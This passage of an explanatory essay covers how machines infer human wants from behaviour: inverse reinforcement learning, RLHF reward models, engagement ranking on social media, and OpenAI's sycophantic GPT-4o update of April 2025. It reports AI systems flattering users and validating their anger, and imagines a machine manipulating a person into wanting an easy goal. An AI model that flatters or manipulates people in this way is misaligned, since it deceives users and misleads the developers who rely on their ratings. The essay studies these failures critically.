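A sensible explanation would include the farmer's mistakes, so one could use it to calculate how far each of his actions fell short of what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes extra information, because people who agree about what someone did can disagree about whether it was a mistake. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds. They therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is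 probably longer than the useless ones.

The conjecture may be wrong. If the farmer has wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for his behaviour might describe both. The program for the rule-follower would then contain the whole sensible explanation plus a line to ignore the wants, making it slightly longer. But people may not have anything as tidy as a reward function in their heads, in which case the shortest program could predict the farmer's behaviour without separating his wants from his mistakes.

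This objection does not help against the anti-rational farmer. The engineer only has to reverse the signs of the rewards and replace "highest" with "lowest" to turn the rational farmer into the anti-rational one. The program stays almost the same length, so if the sensible explanation is among the shortest, its opposite is too.

A machine that served the farmer would have to know which version of the theory was right, because he wants brandy according to one and parrots according to the other. A physicist could also reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, but she would make the same predictions with either version and could use whichever she liked. Nobody thinks this a reason to give up on simple theories in physics, and the argument about the farmer need not count against simplicity in every science.

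People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and they think an engineer has to build some into the program because the program cannot learn them from observation alone. For example, if she assumes that people don't want to be run over, then American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing are making a mistake.

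The machine may also be able to change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can manipulate someone into pursuing a goal that is very easy to achieve. Suppose the engineer has programmed it to assign a 95 per cent probability to the farmer's real wants staying the same after manipulation, and 5 per cent to their changing along with his behaviour. If it leaves him alone, he gets a reward of 10. If it manipulates him, he gets 200 if his wants change and 2 if they don't, so his expected reward is 11.9. A machine that maximised his expected reward would manipulate him, even though he would very probably be worse off.

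### Noise and strength

Ng and Russell's way of picking a reward function has another weakness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that methods of this kind treat the person's behaviour as clearly better than every alternative, although real people are inconsistent and sometimes choose badly. Many researchers therefore use a model of noisy choice, in which the probability of an action is

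P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)).

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if he takes action a and then acts optimally. The number β is a measure of how reliably he chooses the better action. At β = 0 he picks at random, and as β rises he makes fewer and fewer mistakes. With only two options, he picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between their Q values.

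With this model, an engineer can learn the strength of the farmer's wants as well as their order. If the farmer picks brandy over cheese 88 times in 100, the gap between them multiplied by β is about 2. If he picks cheese over parrots 73 times in 100, that product is about 1. Assuming that β is the same for both choices, the gap between brandy and cheese is twice the gap between cheese and parrots.

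But she can't work out the size of either gap. If β = 1 and the gap is 2, he chooses the brandy 88 per cent of the time, and he does the same if β = 2 and the gap is 1. He may want brandy much more than cheese and be careless, or want it only a little more and be careful. Offering him lotteries or putting him in other environments would not help, because doubling every reward and halving β never changes the probability of any choice.

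If β never changes, the engineer lacks only the unit of measurement, which she can choose freely. The difficulty is more serious if β varies. Suppose the farmer chose between brandy and cheese in the morning with β = 1, and between cheese and parrots in the evening, when he was tired, with β = ½. The two gaps are then equal. If his neighbour also picks brandy over cheese 88 times in 100, the engineer cannot tell which of them would miss the brandy more, because one of them may be choosing more carefully.

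Noise is also a poor model of mistakes that people make repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues on people who put things off or plan badly in the same way every time. An engineer who treats such mistakes as noise will conclude that people want the results, just as she would conclude that the American visitors wanted to be hit if they stepped in front of cars every day.

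### What different surroundings can settle

Varied surroundings become very useful if the engineer knows the planner, including β. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study people who choose by a closely related rule. In their model, a person gets a bonus for varying his choices, and the weight of the bonus, λ, corresponds to 1/β. They assume that the engineer knows λ, the discount factor, the environment, and the exact probability of every action in every state.

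Even then, one environment is not enough. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some chance, and for any values v one cares to assign to the states, there is exactly one reward function that fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and the sum runs over every possible next state. With ten states and three actions, the engineer has thirty rewards to find. The farmer's choices give her only twenty independent numbers, since the three probabilities in each state have to add up to one. She is free to choose the other ten.

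What she cannot separate is the reward for doing something from the value of where it leads. Suppose that each autumn the farmer decides whether to feed a calf through the winter or sell it. If he feeds it, he has a cow for one year. Let λ be 1 and γ be ½. He feeds the calf 88 per cent of the time, so feeding must be worth 2 more to him than selling:

(pleasure of feeding) + ½ × (worth of the cow) = 2.

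A man who feeds calves may value the feeding at 0 and a cow at 4, or the feeding at 2 and the cow at 0. He may even dislike the feeding, valuing it at −1, and value the cow at 6. Shifting reward between an action and the state that follows it in this way is called *potential shaping*, and it never changes his behaviour as long as his surroundings stay the same.

If a disease now kills half the calves before spring, the cow counts for ¼ of its worth in the farmer's decision instead of ½. A farmer who wanted only the cow would then feed his calf 73 per cent of the time, while one who just enjoyed feeding calves would still do so 88 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a person's behaviour in two different environments, or under two discount factors, is generally enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. The environments must differ in ways that affect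 the value of the person's actions, and his rewards must be the same in both.

Observing the farmer in different environments can also show the engineer that she is wrong. In a single environment, some reward function fits whatever he does, as long as he sometimes takes every action, so she is in the same position as the economist who had seen him lose one sack. Under the theorem about two environments, either the two sets of choices fix the reward function up to a constant, or no single reward function fits both. In the calf example, she would need a third environment to test her model. If his choices in the first two had shown that he wanted only the cow, she would expect him to feed and sell the calf equally often in a year when every calf was sure to die. If he still fed it most of the time, she would have to give up the reward function or something else in her model.

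Varied budgets helped the economist for much the same reason, since purchases could contradict each other only if the budget lines crossed. But an anti-rational farmer with the opposite rewards would still pass all these tests. The engineer has ruled him out beforehand by assuming that she knows the planner, the rule that turns the farmer's rewards into behaviour.

Later papers give more exact conditions for inferring rewards from behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows when observing two or three people with the same rewards but different surroundings is enough to identify those rewards. The 2026 survey describes a proof that an engineer does not always need the exact reward. If she watches people in environments whose transition tables are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, the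 reward function she learns will also work in new environments.

An engineer who has only one environment can still get a single answer by adding an assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such assumptions. Econometricians often fix the reward for one action in each state at zero. In machine learning, a common assumption is that rewards depend only on the state a person is in, not on what he does there. The note stresses that the ambiguity is a property of the model, so a better estimation method would not remove it.

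These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. The farmer has only one possible action in the following year, whether or not he has a cow. If the engineer sets the reward for that action to zero, she must conclude that the cow is worth nothing to him and that he enjoys feeding calves. If she assumes instead that only states have rewards, she must conclude that feeding and selling are equally pleasant and that he wants the cow. She would predict his behaviour equally well under either assumption until the disease came.

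*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potential shaping to more general kinds of states and actions. It also points out that a person's behaviour does not restrict the rewards in situations he never reaches. If the farmer always keeps enough grain for bread, the engineer never sees what the farmer would do if he were starving, which is when the urgency of his wants matters most.

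### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to lose, hoping to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call. An engineer trying to tell them apart need not rely on her behaviour alone.

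If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The difference would be clear as long as the parts of the program do what their names suggest. The parts of a human brain have no labels, so with a human Alice we would have to work out which parts estimate chances and which represent what she wants. We could watch what she does when she can see Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann think that interpreting behaviour in this way already involves many normative assumptions.

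Mason and her colleagues measured cortisol in mink, which gave them physiological evidence. They could use it only because they assumed that a rise in this stress hormone is bad for a mink. That assumption seems safe, but they would have had to defend it if a mink were anti-rational and pushed hardest for what it liked least.

### When the model of the person is wrong

No engineer knows the planner exactly, so it matters how much harm a wrong assumption about it does. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular mistake if an engineer who makes that mistake would still learn, from unlimited data, a reward function equivalent to the true one. They consider a weaker equivalence, in which the two reward functions have the same best policies, and a stronger one, in which they rank all policies in the same order.

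They prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when you can turn one into the other through three kinds of change: potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. They also prove that a model is robust to a mistake exactly when the mistake has the same effect as replacing the true reward function with an equivalent one.

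A wrong β therefore does not change the ranking of policies. If the engineer assumes β = 1 when the farmer's β is 2, she will think all his rewards are twice as large as they are, but she will still rank his policies correctly.

A wrong discount factor can be worse. Suppose the farmer can choose brandy today, which is worth 3 to him, tobacco in a year, which is worth 4, or nothing. His discount factor is ½, so the tobacco counts as only 2 when he chooses. The engineer knows his β and can infer from his choices that he values the brandy at 3 more than nothing and the delayed tobacco at 2 more than nothing. But if she thinks his discount factor is 0.9, she will calculate that tobacco without the delay is worth 2/0.9, or about 2.2. She will then rank it below brandy, although he would choose tobacco if he could have either today.

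More data may or may not expose a wrong discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports experiments with several experts who had the same rewards but different discount factors. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors allowed any reward function to fit. With two experts in a toy problem, the researchers found exactly one reward function, apart from a constant, for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. An engineer who had settled on one pair might think its reward function was correct because no other fitted.

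Small errors in the data can matter too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how much the inferred reward changes when the observed policy or the model's parameters are slightly wrong. In the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the gap is about 4.6 for a farmer who picks brandy 99 per cent of the time and about 6.9 for one who picks it 99.9 per cent of the time. The engineer would need hundreds of choices to tell them apart, and nine extra mistakes in a thousand choices would cut her estimate for the second farmer by a third. The model therefore estimates the strength of a want least reliably when people almost never give it up.

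*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to compute a reward function under the noisy-choice model. It acknowledges that when people do not choose as the model assumes, the computed function is still well defined but may not be their actual reward.

An observer may be unsure of an agent's beliefs as well as its wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) focuses on the agent's *world model*, its picture of how things work and what its actions will lead to, rather than its reward function. The paper assumes that past behaviour leaves several world models possible, and examines what an AI system might do under each of them when its circumstances change. Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado, would be a simple case.

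A person's surroundings also include other people. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to what another player does. If a researcher sees the two players follow only one fixed pair of policies, it can be impossible to recover the responding player's exact reward, or even a reward that would lead to nearly the same responses to other policies. Tony and Vince, who both gave nothing to the Christmas fair, are an example as long as none of their neighbours gives anything.

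## Ratings and clicks as evidence of human values

The developers of a language model, a program that answers questions by generating text, usually ask raters to read a question and two of the model's answers and pick the better one. The developers collect many of these choices, look for scores for the answers that would explain them, and train the model to write answers that score highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

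### From comparisons to a trained model

The developers assume that each answer has a reward, r, and that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry formula. It is the noisy-choice rule for two options with β set to 1, so raters pick A 73 per cent of the time if the gap in A's favour is 1 and 95 per cent if it is 3.

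Nobody can rate every possible answer, so the developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to take a question and an answer and produce a number. They adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual measure of how poorly the model fits those choices, the *loss*, which is the sum of −ln P over all the choices, where P is the probability the model gave to each one. A choice given a probability of 0.73 adds 0.31 to the loss, and one given 0.27 adds 1.31.

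The last step is to train the language model itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does this. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes answers to a prompt, and the developers score them using reward signals from several sources and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

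Developers can test a reward model by holding back some of the raters' comparisons and checking whether it predicts them. A model that passes may still be wrong about how much raters care or why they chose as they did.

### Sixty raters and forty

A visitor asks how to get from the town centre to the hospital. Answer A gives the route by car in one line. Answer B gives the same route and the bus route too, so it takes longer to read. Of a hundred raters, sixty have cars and mildly prefer A, while the other forty have no car and find A useless. If each rater picks the answer that suits her, A wins 60 comparisons out of 100, and the gap that fits best is

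r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

The language model then learns to favour the answer for drivers.

If different people's gains and losses can be added up, A might spare each of the sixty drivers 1 unit of trouble and cause each of the other forty 10 units. B would then be better by 340 units. The fitted gap would still be 0.41 if the forty lost 1,000 units each. It would also be 0.41 if all hundred raters had the same mild preference and each picked A six times in ten.

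Choices retain some information about the strength of preferences if people with mild preferences waver. If everyone chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with gaps of 1 for the drivers and 10 for the others, the drivers would pick A only 73 per cent of the time and the others almost never would. A would get about 44 votes in 100 and lose. But this protection soon fails, because someone who already picks B every time cannot show that she needs it more. With eighty drivers and twenty others, A would get 58 votes and win, although the twenty would lose 200 units and the eighty would gain only 80.

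The reward model in this example receives the question and the answers, but not whether the rater has a car. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but does not reach the reward model, and argues that it can lead to strange or undesirable results. The paper connects hidden context with failures including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers its developers trained it to refuse.

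The paper proposes estimating a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something the developers have not recorded may be dividing the raters. The developers can then train the model to avoid answers that might be very bad for some people, even if they do well on average. In the hospital example, this could favour B. However, the estimates still come from choices between pairs of answers, and the paper leaves open the conditions under which they are accurate. The developers could learn that raters disagree about A without learning that forty of them cannot reach the hospital.

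Pooling can also make the result depend on which other answers the raters see. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the usual way of pooling raters is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Suppose a third answer, C, gives only a bus timetable. The sixty drivers rank A first, B second and C third, and the forty others rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. If raters compare every pair equally often, B now gets a higher reward than A, although sixty of the hundred still prefer A to B. Here this helps the forty, but a different third answer could have increased A's lead.

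Tan and colleagues suggest several other ways to combine judgments. When the question is whether an answer is harmful, developers could choose raters from the people it would affect most, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Either rule would help the people without cars. But developers would need to know who was most affected before they counted the votes, and they could not learn this from the votes themselves. They would have to judge how much each group stood to lose, as the relief committee did when it had to choose between sending food and stone for a monument.

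### What a rater's choice expresses

Even a single rater's choice can be interpreted in different ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is also used to train robots and game-playing programs, with raters comparing short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that a rater prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that she prefers the clip with the lower *regret*, meaning the one in which the machine's decisions were closer to the best it could have made.

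They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car is heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first clip then has a total reward of 0 and the second has −5, so a rater who added up the rewards would prefer the first, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

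When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (total reward + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still get from a situation. The first car begins in safety, where V is 0, and ends where it cannot avoid the crash, where V is −100. Its regret is 100. The second begins where a scrape is the best it can hope for, so V is −5. It then loses 5 and ends in safety, so its regret is 0.

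To find out which model fits real raters better, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each player then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

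The researchers had told the players what everything was worth, so they knew the reward function in advance. Unlike an economist watching a household, they could therefore test a theory of how people express their goals without inferring the goals from the same choices.

A program that treated every choice as a coin toss would have had an average loss of 0.69. The total-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model predicted better, but neither predicted well. A model that gave every choice the players made a probability of about 54 per cent would have a loss of roughly 0.62, and one that gave each about 57 per cent would have a loss of roughly 0.57.

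The researchers also used the preferences to teach a program to drive the van. With few preferences to learn from, the program more often drove almost perfectly when it used the regret model. With many, it drove almost perfectly with either model, though nearly always slightly better with the regret model. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the total-reward model, because without that part, a program using that model drove worse than one that moved at random.

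Knox and colleagues also prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people choose by total reward, the comparisons may not be enough. In one example, a player can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. He should gamble if the prize is 11 and stay safe if it is 9. But a rater who judges only by what happened, and never makes a mistake, prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases. Her choices reveal the order of the three outcomes but not how much better one is than another. A rater who judges by regret prefers even a losing gamble to safety when the prize is 11, and safety to even a winning gamble when the prize is 9, so her choices show which decision was right.

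Comparing clips by total reward can also fail to show whether a task is worth finishing. A robot might lose 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. If 2 points were added to every step, the robot would gain 1 point per step and earn the most by never arriving. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so a rater comparing them would make the same choices as before.

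When raters compare answers from a language model, each clip normally contains only one action, the answer. Under the total-reward model, their choices therefore contain no information about how much they value later results compared with immediate ones. A student might prefer a hint to a full solution because it will help her learn, or because it is quicker to read. The reward model gives the hint a higher score in either case, so the score can't be used to tell which reason she had.

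The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that raters can recognise a good decision. This may be plausible in the example of the van and the sheep, but it is less so for legal advice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the design of the rating screen can influence which they judge. Their proof also assumes that the rater follows the regret model, so it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's point that no one can tell from behaviour alone which rule a person is following.

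### When one more item is too many

Social media companies have far more clicks than ratings. A user makes a choice when he opens one post and scrolls past another. Companies that rank posts by how likely he is to respond to them treat such choices as revealed preferences. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response, including replying and lingering for at least two minutes.

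Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare inferring what users want from their clicks to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl would be better evidence that the guest wanted more.

They model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one looks only at the item in front of him and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next. When he does not, the thoughtful one decides whether to stay. She gets an average value v from each item while she is still interested, and after each item she remains interested with probability q. Every item also takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. Once she has had enough she wants to leave, but she has to wait until the impulsive one lets her.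 The average number of items in a visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the visit is worth, on average,

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The thoughtful one knows all this, and does not open the app if the second figure is negative.

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the impulsive self wants one more (p) | Items per visit | Value of the visit to the thoughtful self |
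|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | She stays away | 0 |

If a company made its posts steadily more tempting, visits would double in length and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the posts' temptingness changes, the longest visits are worth exactly nothing to the user.

The company could also have doubled the length of visits by choosing posts that held the thoughtful self's interest for longer. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the average visit again has 20 items, but it is now worth 20 to her. The company cannot tell from the length of visits which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company cares only about its users' happiness, and even then it would have this problem.

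If posts become more enjoyable as they become more tempting, the value of a visit may rise at first and then fall, while visits keep getting longer. Long visits are therefore not in themselves a bad sign, and making posts as dull as possible would not help.

In the model, the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's real ones. That is a decision about which choices to trust, like discarding the forms on which a tick may have misled the farmer. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is time well spent would interpret the same visits differently.

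### Asking people what they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets, mixed in random order, and asked of each tweet whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

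The users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. If Twitter had judged only by time spent, it would have concluded that its users were getting more of what they wanted.

The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. The political tweets it chose showed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

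These results are what one would expect if people respond on impulse to posts they would rather not see, but they do not prove that impulse is the reason. Users may have told the researchers they wanted calmer politics because that answer sounded better, a problem that is partly why economists distrust surveys. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered their feeds at only one moment.

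Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user had rated highest. It had less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Perhaps people would have welcomed polite tweets from opponents, but each feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets. When the researchers broke ties between equally liked tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers did not see more from their own side.

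A newer study shows that clicks differ in what they reveal. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked the users how important they found nineteen basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence, and used a language model to label the values in the posts. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the posts. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

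Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats replies went slightly against those values. People often reply to a post to argue with it. Only 6.8 per cent of the responses were replies, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they argue again. They have not yet tested this experimentally, and their response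 data came from just 149 participants. But if they are right, X mistook arguments for requests for more such posts, and could have avoided much of the damage by giving replies less weight.

### The update that flattered people

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer can also mislead developers, although it looks more deliberate than lingering over a tweet. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic; according to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

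OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A small change in the weight given to thumbs ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If thumbs count for 20 per cent, the honest answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If they count for 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by the same margin. Training then makes flattery more likely everywhere, including in conversations where the user would have preferred the truth.

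OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

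This is OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. Because OpenAI made several changes together, nobody can tell from the account how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But it shows that ratings and a trial can both be favourable and still be wrong. Both recorded how people reacted at the time. Someone who has just heard that his business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and he may not find out for a year that the plan was bad.

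### Preferences made from reasons

One response to such failures is to collect better preferences. Tan and colleagues think developers should instead stop treating preferences as the goal. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using ideas such as health, beauty and honesty, and that a preference records only that one option came out ahead.

They divide a decision into three stages: a person evaluates the options in several respects, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then chooses. The farmer might rate his parrots highly as company and poorly as a use of grain, and decide to keep them. After his sister moved in, a machine that had learned only his final ranking would still predict that he would keep them, while one that had learned he kept them for company would at least have reason to ask him again.

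Sometimes people cannot weigh their options against each other. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet not think them equally good. A reward function gives each option a number, so one must score higher or the two must tie. Tan and colleagues think a good assistant would admit that the choice is hard and help her make it.

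Tan and colleagues also question whether raters express preferences at all. Developers often ask raters how well an answer follows the user's instructions, or whether it is harmless. A rater can recognise a good answer to a question about tax law without wanting to read about tax law. Her choice is a judgment about whether the answer is good of its kind. Tan and colleagues conclude that developers who use such ratings are already training their models to meet standards for a role, even when they say they are satisfying preferences.

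In the hospital example, the sixty drivers will pick A if the developers ask which answer they would rather have, but many of them might pick B if asked which answer is better for a visitor who may not have a car. The other forty people's needs would then count because the drivers had considered them, and nobody would have to measure how strongly anyone felt.

Tan and colleagues would therefore train a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which they think society should agree on. The assistant would still learn what each user prefers, but it would not always act on those preferences. It might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone, for example, and it would not manipulate people into wanting something easier to provide.

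This proposal still requires evidence of what people think a good assistant would do, which developers will probably gather by asking people to judge examples. The answers will depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. People's reasons also aren't always a better guide than their choices, since people sometimes invent reasons afterwards, like the man who drove through a snowstorm to justify the price of his ticket. But a developer who knows someone's reasons can notice when that person's choices conflict with them.

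### The case for keeping the ratings

Tan and colleagues do not want to abandon preference data. They accept that a single reward function can work well for limited tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. A tool built for one such task will also do limited damage if its reward function is slightly wrong.

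A defender of ratings can also argue that developers who stopped using them would have to rely more on their own idea of what users need, and users would have one less way to show that the idea was wrong. OpenAI found thumbs-down ratings useful for this purpose because they usually mean that an answer has failed. Its expert testers were right about the flattering update, but experts can be wrong, and a company that always preferred their opinion to its users' would have no way of finding out.

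The failures also have different causes, and the data is still of some use despite most of them. Developers can ask raters a clearer question, record who the raters are, or adopt a better model of how they choose, as Knox and colleagues did. The X study suggests that following an account or reposting something is better evidence of a person's values than replying. Developers can therefore keep learning from choices, but they need to know more about each choice than which option the person picked.

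Recent proposals mostly combine choices with other evidence. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use those predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, and platforms still rank mainly by engagement.

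After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and would hold back a model because of its testers' doubts, even if users in a trial liked it. It also planned to let people choose between several default personalities, because it thought no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. In the hospital example, this would be like letting people say whether they drive.

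The company also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery, because a user who later regrets acting on bad advice can say so. But what people want may change over a year of using an assistant. Tan and colleagues point out that people's preferences can adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings, and that a system that tries to satisfy preferences may end up changing them. A user who has come to depend on constant reassurance may be very satisfied with a model that provides it, and rate it highly throughout the year.
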